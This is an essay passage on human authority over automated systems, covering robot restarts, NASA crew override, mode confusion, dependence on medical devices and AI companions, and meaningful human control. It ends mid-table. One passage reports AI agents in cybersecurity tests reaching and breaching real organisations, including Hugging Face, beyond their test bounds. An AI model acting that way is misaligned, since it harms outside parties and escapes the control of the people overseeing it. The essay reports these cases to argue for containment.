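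After a robot stops because someone has entered a fenced area, restarting it normally takes two separate human actions. First, someone resets the safety system from outside the danger area, where they can see that nobody is inside. The reset must not start the robot, only allow the controls to accept a start command. Someone then has to give that command. ISO 13849-1, the machinery standard that defines performance levels a to e, requires the reset to be deliberate and to take effect only if the safeguards are working.

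In an accident described by OSHA, a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally turned on its power, and the arm struck the worker's hand. Turning on the power should never have made the robot move. Starting it should have required a separate action. The worker could also have used lockout, which means disconnecting the power and securing the switch with a personal padlock so that nobody else can turn the power back on.

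Under these rules, the machine may switch itself to a more protective mode, but only a deliberate human act can return it to the hazardous mode. This is sensible because a needless restart can kill someone, whereas stopping needlessly only loses a minute of production.

Speed and separation monitoring is an exception. Once the worker has moved far enough away, the robot may resume its path without anyone pressing a button. In *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012) describe a system of this kind that they built at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Laser scanners measured the position and velocity of people or other moving objects, and a computer sent the robot a stop or restart command based on the separation distance. OSHA also permits automatic resumption after a monitored standstill, if the system can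 verify that nobody is in the space.

Another accident OSHA describes suggests where this exception should end. A service worker was cleaning the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume, and the robot struck the worker. The controls allowed the robot to move when the beam was clear, but a clear beam doesn't prove that nobody is within reach. Someone who walks through a beam at a gate may still be standing on the other side.

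Automatic restarting is reasonable only when the sensors continuously cover every place where a person could be. If they cover only the entrance, someone needs to look inside before the machine restarts. With full coverage, people still make a deliberate decision to allow restarting, but they make it when they design and approve the installation. If a worker later stacks boxes that hide part of the floor from a scanner, the sensors no longer provide the coverage on which that decision was based.

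The rule also assumes that everyone can tell which mode is more protective. Stopping usually is, but if the robot has pinned someone's hand against the bench, stopping keeps the hand trapped. The robot should then release the pressure or back away along a safe path. Engineers have to plan for this case separately, because a controller that freezes the arm would follow the rule and still prolong the injury.

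### People aboard a spacecraft

Unlike a factory worker who can step back from a robot, an astronaut can't leave a rocket during launch. NASA, the US space agency, therefore requires a human-rating certification before it flies people on its missions. *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023) defines this certification as the Administrator's written authorisation to operate a system within set limits on defined missions. The agency's procedural rules add that a programme must maintain the rating throughout the system's life, and that the rating covers only "carefully managed missions".

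A rocket can need human-rating certification on one flight and not on the next. NASA gives the example of a propulsion module that launches without a crew and later docks with a crewed spacecraft. The module must meet some human-rating requirements when it comes near the crew, but the rocket that launched it does not need certification. Likewise, SpaceX launches both its cargo and crew capsules on the Falcon 9 rocket, but it obtained human-rating certification for Crew Dragon only in 2020, according to NASA's inspector general.

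To go from carrying cargo to carrying people, a vehicle needs several additional capabilities:

- It must survive at least one failure without a catastrophe, except where NASA accepts another way of controlling the hazard. Engineers can't count emergency equipment towards this, because a fire extinguisher doesn't prevent a fire.
- It must tolerate at least one accidental action by an operator, even if a component has already failed.
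- It must perform the functions that keep the crew alive without help from Earth.
- It must give the crew a way to leave the launch pad quickly, and a way to abort at any point from the pad to orbit.

Boeing's Starliner capsule developed propulsion problems on its first crewed test flight in June 2024. NASA accepted the risk of losing the capsule on the return to Earth, but not with its two astronauts aboard, so it kept them on the space station and let Starliner return empty that September. The astronauts came home on a Crew Dragon in March 2025, nearly ten months after setting out on a mission planned to last about ten days.

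#### Manual control and override

NASA also requires that the crew have manual control of the spacecraft's path and its attitude, the direction in which it points. At a minimum, they must be able to bypass the automatic guidance and command any path that the flight controls can produce. NASA does not allow a design that only lets them choose among options from the guidance computer. The drone system whose dispatcher could choose only between two routes over a school would not meet this requirement.

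The main exception covers roughly the first 100,000 feet (about 30 km) of ascent. During this stage, a small steering error could break up or overheat the rocket, and the crew would have no independent way to find a safe path. Manual control gains them nothing if they can only copy the computer's instructions. NASA also requires displays, windows or other tools that show the crew what the vehicle is doing, because they can't fly it safely without that information.

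A separate requirement lets the crew override high-level automation, including an automatic abort, unless the switch to manual control would cause a catastrophe. The exception is reasonable, but if engineers design a vehicle so that people can never safely take over, they can use the exception to justify leaving out the override.

In a March 2026 audit, NASA's inspector general reported that NASA and SpaceX disagree on whether the lander SpaceX is developing to carry astronauts to the Moon's surface meets the manual control requirement. The dispute concerns the crew's ability to override automated systems during descent, according to the space journalist Leonard David. The auditors called manual control "a key element" of the lander's certification, in a passage quoted by ArcaMax. They also criticised the plans for uncrewed demonstration flights for departing from the principle of "test like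 you fly", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*. An uncrewed landing can prove that the automation works but not that a crew could take over from it.

An earlier NASA presentation lists manual control, fault tolerance and crew escape as the few requirements that always cause the most trouble. Developers can argue that a sufficiently reliable computer makes manual control unnecessary, and that extra controls add weight and new ways to make mistakes. NASA answers that engineers cannot validate the reliability analysis well enough to drop the prescribed features altogether. NASA's argument is strong for a lander with few flights behind it. It weakens as a vehicle builds up a record, but only for the conditions in which the vehicle has flown.

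#### Abort and destruct commands

During ascent, the spacecraft must monitor its rocket and start an abort automatically if it detects an impending catastrophic failure, because a person may not have time to react. The crew and the ground controllers must each also be able to start an abort, since they may have information that the automatic system lacks. NASA counts three crewed launch vehicles that failed catastrophically on the pad or during ascent, one Space Shuttle and two Soyuz. Both Soyuz crews survived because they had a robust abort system.

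Here too, the machine may start the protective action itself, and the abort goes ahead unless the crew override it. But an abort is itself dangerous. If a faulty sensor triggers one on a healthy rocket, continuing the ascent to orbit may be safer, so the crew need the authority to override the abort when time allows.

Many rockets have a flight-termination system, which can destroy the rocket to keep it from reaching a populated area. Engineers sometimes load the rules for using it before launch. On a cargo flight, the rocket can break up as soon as the command arrives. With people aboard, the command must first trigger an abort, and the rocket can be destroyed only after the crew has had time to get away.

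That delay shifts some of the risk onto people on the ground. If a stray rocket is heading towards a town at 500 m/s and the crew need three seconds to escape, the rocket travels another 1.5 km before it breaks up. Range officials can compensate by setting the boundary further from the town, but then they may have to end some flights that might have recovered. No single mode best protects both the crew and the people on the ground, so someone has to decide in advance how to balance their safety.

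#### Authority for people nearby

Astronauts also have some authority over machines they aren't aboard. When an uncrewed spacecraft manoeuvres close to a crewed one, the crew must be able to monitor its path and tell it to hold, continue or break away. On the Moon, people on the surface must be able to watch an uncrewed vehicle land near them and send any commands needed to prevent a catastrophe. People beneath a drone have no comparable power. NASA can give astronauts this authority because they are few, trained and equipped with radios, but a drone company could hardly give it to a whole town.

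### Mode confusion

All these arrangements depend on people knowing the current mode and machines registering it correctly. Mode confusion occurs when either fails. A person may believe that the robot is in manual mode when it is in automatic, or the controls may treat an occupied space as empty.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, two human factors researchers, studied the problem in airliners. In a simulator experiment published in 1994, experienced pilots handled routine tasks well but did not fully understand the flight computer's modes, which caused trouble mainly in unusual situations under time pressure. Their 1995 paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, explains why newer automation makes modes harder to follow. A simple machine changes mode only when its operator tells it to. An airliner's automation can also change mode because it has reached a chosen altitude, come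 close to a safety limit or received an input from the other pilot, so a pilot can be wrong about the mode even if she remembers everything she has done.

The accident involving Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 followed this pattern. The pilots were too high on their approach, and the pilot flying selected a mode that he expected to help the plane descend. Because the selected altitude was above the plane's, the automation began a climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a "hold" mode in which it no longer adjusted engine power to control speed.

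None of the pilots noticed that they had lost automatic speed control. The plane slowed to more than 30 knots below its target speed and hit a seawall short of the runway, killing three of the 307 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2014 report attributed the accident to the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach. It listed the complexity of the automation and shortcomings in Boeing's documentation and the airline's training as contributing factors. The pilots had full authority to add power throughout, but they did not realise they needed to until it was too late.

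People can also be wrong about which mode a system is operating in because they misjudge what it can reach. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The tests were supposed to affect only test systems. Once the models could reach real ones, people outside the tests were exposed, while the testers still assumed test conditions.

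A separate case that month involved OpenAI, another AI company, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had probably attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face had noticed the harm before OpenAI, which had the power to stop the agents, knew they were responsible.

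Before switching on a robot, factory engineers would put a fence or sensor at the boundary and check that it worked, rather than rely on a sign reading "test area" to keep the robot away from people. Testers of AI agents can similarly check from outside the test whether anything can get out, and stop the run automatically if something does. They also need a contact whom outsiders can reach quickly, because the first person to discover that something has got out may not have known about the test.

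## When people depend on the system and stopping is not safe

In June 2021 the medical company Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because users could inhale particles of crumbling foam. It told people who used the machines for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing at night, to stop using them. It told people on life-sustaining ventilators, which contained the same foam, to keep using them until they had spoken to a doctor, because they could have died if they stopped.

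Stopping a machine usually protects the people exposed to it, such as a worker beside a factory robot, but it may harm the people who depend on it. The ventilator patients were exposed to the foam and also depended on the ventilators for air.

### The dependence test

Engineers can find out whether anyone depends on a system by asking who would be harmed if the service ended now, and how soon. How soon the harm would come determines whether a person would have time to respond.

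| System | Who would come to harm | How soon | What could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tool | Normally nobody | – | Nothing needed |
| Ventilator | A patient who can't breathe unaided | Minutes | A nurse with a hand-squeezed bag, then another ventilator |
| Fly-by-wire aircraft | Everyone aboard | Seconds or less in some aircraft | Another computer that is already running |
| Reactor after shutdown | Workers and people living nearby | Hours | Backup pumps and power |

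In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers translate the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. NASA's experimental X-29 was so unstable that its computers made up to forty corrections a second. No pilot could correct that fast, so a rule requiring human takeover after a computer failure would have been useless. But when a ventilator fails, a nurse can keep the patient breathing with a manual resuscitation bag if she hears the alarm and the bag is by the bed.

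A reactor needs cooling even after it has shut down. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at about 6% of full power immediately after shutdown and about 1% an hour later. In a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts, 1% is enough to boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour. When the earthquake struck Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the operating reactors shut down as intended. The tsunami then cut off the power for cooling, and the fuel in three of them melted.

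The test therefore works best on one function at a time. An operator can safely stop a reactor's chain reaction but not its cooling pumps. Even a machine tool may have a function that must keep working after the machine is stopped. If a lathe's clamp opens while the spindle is still turning, the lathe throws the workpiece.

Whether stopping is safe also depends on what else is available. While the clinic in the drone example still stocked rare blood types, a cancelled flight harmed nobody. Now that it doesn't, a cancelled flight might kill a bleeding patient within the hour, even though the drone hasn't changed, so the drone company has to keep checking whether stopping is safe. Sometimes nobody can name the people who depend on a service, such as those who will have a heart attack tonight and need the ambulance dispatch system.

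### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe system goes to a safe state, usually a stop, when something fails. On many lorries, for example, air pressure holds the parking brakes off, so they come on if a hose bursts. A fail-operational system has to keep working after a failure. Engineers have several ways to build one, and often combine them.

The most familiar way to keep a system running through a failure is redundancy, which means having spares of whatever might fail. If two computers disagree, they can't show which one is wrong, but adding a third lets the majority outvote the faulty one. This only works if they don't all fail for the same reason. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the backup guidance unit shut down a fraction of a second before the main one, because both were running the same software and hit the same error. The rocket broke up about 40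 seconds after launch. To guard against this kind of failure, Boeing used three different makes of processor in each of the 777's main flight computers.

Engineers can also design degraded modes, in which the system does less but keeps going. When an Airbus airliner loses reliable sensor data, its computers drop some of the protections that normally keep the pilots from stalling it. This happened to Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in June 2009, after ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew could still fly the plane, but they needed to understand at once what had changed and didn't. They stalled the plane, and it hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

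A third approach is to fall back on a simpler controller. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha recommends pairing a sophisticated, high-performing controller with a plain one that engineers can verify thoroughly. If the first brings the system close to a state the second couldn't recover from, the second takes over. Sha's example is again the 777, whose backup control rules came from the older 747. The approach suits machine-learning systems, which are hard to verify, but only where a simple controller can do the essential part of the work, such as holding a plane level. It wouldn't suit a system whose essential work is talking to people in despair.

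Finally, a system can continue for a limited time. Twin-engined airliners may cross oceans only on routes that stay within a set single-engine flying time of a suitable airport. If an engine fails, the pilots only have to decide whether to turn back or continue to the nearest runway, not whether one engine is good enough in general. A ventilator's battery serves the same purpose if somebody uses its half hour of power to find another supply.

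### What a backup is worth

Suppose an invented life-support device shuts itself down for no good reason at an average rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or once in 10,000 hours. A patient needs it for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. If the rate is constant, the chance of at least one interruption is

P = 1 − e^(−λt) = 1 − e^(−0.0001 × 1,000) ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. Now add a backup that takes over successfully 99% of the time. Only one shutdown in a hundred reaches the patient, so λ falls to 10⁻⁶ and the chance of an interruption to about 0.1%.

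That result assumes that the backup's failures are unrelated to the cause of the shutdown. If one shutdown in ten comes from a power fault that also disables the backup, the backup fails about 11% of the times the patient needs it.

| Design | Chance of interruption in 1,000 hours | Patients affected out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | 9.5% | 48 |
| Independent backup, 99% reliable | 0.1% | fewer than 1 |
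| Same backup, but one shutdown in ten disables it | 1.1% | 5 |
| No backup, and a second sensor that can also stop the device | 18% | 91 |

The last row shows what happens if the engineers add a safeguard without thinking about dependence. They fit a second sensor, just as prone to false alarms as the first, and let either one stop the device. The device is then more likely to stop when it is dangerous, which an exposed person would want, but the rate of needless stops doubles. A shut-off valve's safety integrity level limits only how often it fails to close when needed, so engineers have to set a separate limit for needless closures.

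### Medical devices that adjust themselves

Some medical devices measure the patient and change the treatment without waiting for anyone. Engineers develop them under IEC 60601-1-10, the standard for physiologic closed-loop controllers. When the automatic loop can't continue safely, for instance because a sensor has failed, the device switches to a fallback mode, which the engineers have to choose for each treatment.

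After surgery, a pump may give a patient a drug to keep her blood pressure up. If someone knocks the sensor loose, the reading drops to zero. A controller that acted on that reading would give her a dangerous overdose, but if it stopped the drug, her pressure could collapse within minutes. The best fallback is probably to keep giving the last dose that worked and call a nurse. With an opioid painkiller, the same fallback could be deadly, because a steady dose may slowly stop the patient's breathing while nothing is measuring it. In that case, the pump should reduce the dose or stop.

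A ventilator's fallback can suit one patient and fail another. Many ventilators are designed to open their valves to room air if they break down completely, so that the patient can breathe unassisted. This doesn't help a patient under a muscle relaxant, who can't breathe without the machine.

#### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In an automated delivery system, a sensor under the skin typically measures glucose every five minutes, and software adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. Too much insulin can make the user confused or unconscious, sometimes within an hour. Without any insulin, the blood becomes dangerously acidic, usually over several hours. The pump therefore has no state, including off, that stays safe indefinitely.

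The makers' fallback modes reflect the difference in timing. After 20 minutes without sensor readings, Insulet's Omnipod 5 delivers insulin at the user's programmed background rate or the rate its software recently calculated, whichever is lower. A user with a programmed rate of 0.8 units an hour and a calculated rate of 1.1 would get 0.8. Her blood sugar may rise overnight, but she is less likely to pass out in her sleep. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G continues at a fixed rate for up to four hours and then requires the user to take over.

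Medtronic has also sold pumps that suspend insulin when the user's glucose is too low. If the user doesn't respond, the pump resumes background insulin after two hours at most. Unlike a fenced factory robot, it restarts without a human command, because going too long without insulin could put the user in hospital. Engineers made that choice years earlier, and the user may be asleep when the pump restarts.

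The last of these fallbacks is the user, who needs spare insulin and has to remember how to calculate a dose. After five years of automation she may be out of practice. A sensible clinic would have her run the pump by hand for a day now and then, while nothing is wrong.

### Why a stopped car may not be safe

For driverless vehicles, the nearest thing to a safe state is the minimal risk condition. SAE International's standard J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At level 3 the car may rely on a person to take over, while at levels 4 and 5 it must be able to reach this condition without help. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, a level 3 function, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop itself.

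How "minimal" the risk is depends on where the car stops. Suppose it stops in its lane just past a bend on a motorway, where drivers behind can see it from only 100 metres away. A driver doing 120 km/h travels 50 metres in the 1.5 seconds she takes to react and another 93 metres while braking hard at 6 m/s². She needs 143 metres to stop, so she will hit the car unless she can swerve. The same stop on an empty side street would endanger almost nobody.

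Moving to a better stopping place has its own risks. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its designers intended after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. It had failed to recognise that she was underneath, and staying in the lane would have been much safer.

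Cars stopped in the road also affect people who never chose to ride in them. They can hold up a fire engine, and many cars stopping together can block junctions, as robotaxis have done in San Francisco. A passenger may also depend on the ride. If she is having an asthma attack on the way to hospital, a car that pulls over and waits for a technician delays her treatment. Continuing slowly to the hospital in a degraded mode might be better for her, but the car would need information about the attack, and somebody would need the authority to accept the extra risk to other road users.

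### Implants whose makers withdrew

People can also depend on a system for years and then lose support for it because the company runs out of money. The Argus II, a retinal implant, gave blind people a crude form of vision through a camera mounted on glasses. More than 350 people received one. Its maker, Second Sight, stopped producing it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022 that users could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts.

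Autonomic Technologies, which made a nerve stimulator for cluster headaches, closed in 2019 and left more than 700 people with its implants. One patient, a German engineer, has kept his equipment working by repairing it himself.

The dependence test gives an odd result in these cases. Nobody is harmed on the day the company closes, because the implants still work. Patients are harmed later, each on a different day, when a cable snaps or a battery wears out. Nobody ever orders a stop, so the usual powers to authorise, veto or take over don't help the patient.

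European law now covers part of the problem. Since January 2025, a manufacturer that expects to interrupt or discontinue the supply of a medical device must normally warn the authorities and its direct customers six months ahead if serious harm to patients is reasonably foreseeable. This is in effect a legal dependence test. Six months' notice is useful to a hospital that can buy another brand of catheter, but it does little for a patient whose retinal implant has no equivalent.

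### Emotional reliance on AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that takes on a personality and keeps up a relationship with its user. China's rules on these services, which were meant to curb emotional dependence, took effect on 15 July 2026. *‘Like my lover’*, in The Straits Times, reported that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of the country's large AI platforms, suspended their custom companion features shortly before that date. People who were already dependent lost their companions because of the rules. Users archived their chat histories and posted their last conversations, and one who had spent more than two years with a companion wrote that it was like family.

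The rules forbid virtual partners and family members only for minors, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Companies could therefore have kept offering them to adults and accepted the duties that come with doing so. Doubao let users export their data until mid-October, which allowed them to keep a record of the relationship but not the companion itself.

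Grief posted on social media shows that some users are harmed as soon as the service ends, but it doesn't show how many suffer lasting harm or how severe it is. A 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors suggests that the number at risk could be large. Over 20% of them "only wanted to chat with AI" and not with real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). But a teenager can prefer a chatbot without depending on it.

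#### The human takeover that China dropped

The December 2025 draft included a strong form of human authority. Under Article 11, once a user clearly stated an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation and the provider had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact (Cyberspace Administration of China, *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见*, 2025).

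The final text dropped the requirement for a human to take over but still requires the provider to contact someone who can help the user. Under Article 13, in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the provider must intervene with measures such as offering help, and must promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. A provider could still use human staff, but it could also comply with an automated response to the user and a text message to the guardian or emergency contact. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from Concordia AI, says that the final version removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale.

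OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At the same rate, a companion service with ten million weekly users would have about 15,000 such users each week. If trained staff spoke with each of them for half an hour, and each employee could spend 30 hours a week in these conversations, the service would need roughly 250 employees. If its detector also raised three false alarms for every real case, it would need about 1,000. That would be expensive but feasible for a company of that size. It would be harder for a small company, and badly trained staff might do worse than a careful automated reply.

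Under Article 23 of the draft, providers that found major safety risks in a *user* also had to restrict that user's functions, or suspend or end the service. This could have made matters worse, because a company might have cut off its most fragile users to protect itself. In the final text, Article 24 applies when the *service* poses the risk. This change has had less attention than the loss of human takeover, but it matters to anyone who would be in danger if the companion stopped working during a crisis.

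#### What the rules require now

California enacted SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, in October 2025. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) gives the full text. A second law, SB 1119, will replace SB 243's rules for minors. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties start on 1 July 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

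| Situation | China | California, SB 243 | California, Adam's Law (children) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User shows signs of dependence | Prominent reminder that the content comes from an AI | No specific duty | Measures to stop the chatbot encouraging emotional reliance |
| Long session | Reminder every two hours | Reminder every three hours, for known minors | Default limits of one hour at a time and two hours a day |
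| User expresses suicidal intent | Help, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact | Referral to a crisis service | Referral, and action on a credible and imminent threat, including notice to a parent |
| Service closes | Advance notice, or a prompt announcement if that isn't possible | No duty | None in National Law Review's summary |

Neither China nor California requires a human to join the conversation. China does more about dependence in adults, since it also bars providers from inducing dependence by pandering to users and from making the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. The July 2025 version of the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) had a similar rule, which would have required reasonable steps against emotionally manipulating users to keep them engaged, but the enacted law omits it. China's penalties are low, however. Latham & Watkins put the highest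 fine, for violations that harm someone's life or health, at about US$30,000. California lets injured users sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The pop-up reminder is probably the weakest of these measures. A user who has talked to a companion every night for two years already knows it's a machine, and reminding her doesn't change why she relies on it.

Another Californian proposal would pause a chatbot to protect its user. The Protective AI Use Safety and Escalation (PAUSE) Act, which an Assembly committee analysed in April 2026, would require a chatbot to warn a user who expresses an intention to harm herself or others, and refer her to a crisis line. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) notes that the bill also defines a "crisis interruption pause", which suspends the chatbot's output to break the user's rumination and encourage her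 to seek human support. A pause may save her life if the chatbot is deepening her despair, but it could leave her alone at the worst moment if she has no one else to talk to. Much then depends on whether someone answers when she calls the crisis line. If a person took over the conversation when the chatbot stopped, she would not be left without support.

### Whether the authority to stop carries a duty

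Someone with the authority to stop a system may also have a duty to continue it or hand it over safely. Other fields have long accepted similar duties. A doctor may stop treating a patient, but she generally has to give notice and allow time to find another doctor. In much of the common law, a passer-by has no duty to help a stranger who has collapsed, but once he takes charge of her, he mustn't abandon her in a worse position than he found her in. The reasoning fits autonomous systems well, because others often stop helping once the system arrives, as the clinic's driver did.

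The organisation that puts a system into service should arrange a replacement before anyone needs to stop it. That duty shouldn't fall on the person who presses the button. If a nurse sees a pump overdosing a patient, she should stop it at once, without first proving that a replacement is ready. Holding her responsible for the gap in treatment would teach her to hesitate. An emergency stop therefore needs different rules from a planned withdrawal, even if both switch off the same machine.

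The organisation's obligations also depend on how soon stopping the system would cause harm. If harm would follow in seconds, the system has to keep running by itself. If it would take hours, someone who can take over has to be on call, and if it would take months, notice and a successor may be enough. No organisation can owe more than a safe handover, because otherwise a company could never discontinue a product that anyone still used.

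Critics can object that even this much would let operators make themselves impossible to switch off. A company that wanted to escape a regulator could make users dependent as fast as possible, then argue, perhaps correctly, that any order to stop would hurt them. OpenAI faced pressure from users to keep a model running in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the old model, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had planned this.

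The best solution is to plan the withdrawal before people come to depend on the system. A regulator could refuse permission to expand until the operator has shown how the service would end, who would take over, and how it would pay for the transition. The regulator could then still stop the company, because the service would continue without it. Britain already treats household energy this way. When more than two dozen suppliers failed from 2021 onwards, the regulator Ofgem moved most of their customers to other suppliers. Nobody lost power as a result, and none of the failed companies could use its customers' dependence to protect itself.

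Planning often costs less than one might expect. Suppose the maker of an implant with 400 users sets aside $2,000 per user per year for ten years of spare parts and technical help. That comes to $8 million, or $20,000 per device. The Argus II sold for about $150,000, so a similar fund would have added roughly 13% to its price. The money would have to be held in a trust that creditors couldn't reach, along with the designs and software another firm would need.

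The reply is weaker where dependence grows unnoticed. A rule that made the clinic keep its own stock of rare blood would remove much of the reason for using drones. A smaller precaution is to cancel the drones for one announced day every few months and see whether the clinic copes. If it can't, the people responsible find out while the drones can still fly.

Handing users over to another provider may not work for AI companions. Electricity from one supplier is as good as from another, but a user who has lost a particular companion may not want a substitute. A provider could still end the service gradually, tell users well in advance, and have people available to help those who take it badly. China's Article 20 requires advance notice where possible, but doesn't say how long it must be.

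## What makes human control meaningful

A company can give a dispatcher the authority to ground a drone without giving her the time or information to use that authority well. She then lacks what is usually called meaningful human control, which is control good enough to make the system respond to human reasons and to make someone responsible for its effects. People have argued for more than a decade about what such control requires.

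### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, began circulating papers on the idea in 2013, including one in April on Britain's policy towards "killer robots". Amoroso and Tamburrini credit Article 36 with moving human control to the centre of the discussion in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. They suggest that diplomats welcomed the phrase because anyone can understand it and because it let them stop arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins. It is also vague enough that states can support it together while settling little of what they disagree about.

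Roff, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper written with Richard Moyes of Article 36, begins with two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. And a person who presses "fire" because a computer prompts her to, without understanding what is going on, does not control the weapon in any substantial sense. The paper then lists four elements that strengthen human control over any technology:

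- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome she wants, how the technology works and the place where it will operate.
- A person starts the process while that information still holds, and timely intervention remains possible.
- People answer for the results, to a certain standard.

When events move too fast for a person to intervene in time, Roff and Moyes allow another system to do so. They also leave it to the political process to determine how much of each element of control is enough.

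### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for everyday actions. They hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. A phobia can stop someone from responding to reasons she accepts, while brainwashing makes her act on reasons that aren't hers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions it must meet for human control to be meaningful.

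The tracking condition requires the system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". It must also respond to the facts that bear on those reasons. A drone that meets the condition would go elsewhere if children were playing at its landing site, but would otherwise land. A drone that only avoids a school's boundary on a map tracks the school and not the children, who may be in the park that day. Image classifiers can make the same kind of mistake. One learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

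Whether a system tracks the facts can depend on what its users know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high. It tracks the fuel for a crew who know about the error, but not for a new crew who don't.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose a drone's engineers know that its landing sensor can't detect overhead wires, but assume that the pilots will deal with them. The pilots accept responsibility for landings, but believe that the sensor detects wires. The condition isn't met, because the necessary understanding is split between the engineers and the pilots.

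Responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice, as it does for a driver who causes a crash after choosing to drink. A pilot should likewise check before take-off that her aircraft will let her do her duty. If its designers made it impossible for her to find a flaw, responsibility traces back to them.

Neither condition requires anyone to be nearby or to act at the last moment. The relevant reasons needn't be the operator's, since a driverless car should follow traffic law even if its passenger wants to speed. Engineers can also meet the tracking condition by changing the surroundings, for instance by building a separate lane for cars that can't cope with cyclists.

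Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, which is why she is fully to blame.

### Four properties to test

Tracking and tracing don't tell an engineer what to build, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) translates them into four properties. The drone company could test for these as follows.

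**An explicit moral domain.** Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would add what the system ought and ought not to do. For example, a drone shouldn't hover outside a bedroom window, even though it can. An engineer can check whether the company has written these limits down and whom it consulted, then test whether the drone can be flown past them.

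**Compatible representations.** The people and the software need compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. The crew of Asiana Flight 214, for example, misunderstood what their plane's automation would do. An engineer can test for compatibility by pausing a simulated drone flight at random, asking the pilot which mode the drone is in and what it will do next, and comparing her answers with the software's record.

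**People's ability and authority should match their responsibility.** Engineers can test ability by comparing how long pilots take to respond to an alarm with the time a real hazard would allow. A manager who approves an AI system's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates has final authority but isn't exercising it.

**Explicit links to responsible people.** An engineer can pick ten actions from the flight log, try to trace each to a recorded decision and a named person, and ask whether that person knew they would be accountable for the action. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that requiring explicit links may be stricter than the original tracing condition, but they consider it necessary for anyone to be able to inspect the links.

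Some of these tests have firmer answers than others. Researchers can measure whether a pilot can respond in four seconds, but people disagree about what a drone ought to do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the moral boundaries will stay blurred, and want people rather than machines to decide when to depart from them.

### Calvert's nine principles

Other researchers have proposed frameworks for weapons and cars. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tries to combine them into nine principles for any autonomous system. He separates "proximal" control, by people and machines close to the operation, from "distal" control, by those further away, such as designers and regulators.

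| Principle | What an engineer could check for the drone |
|---|---|
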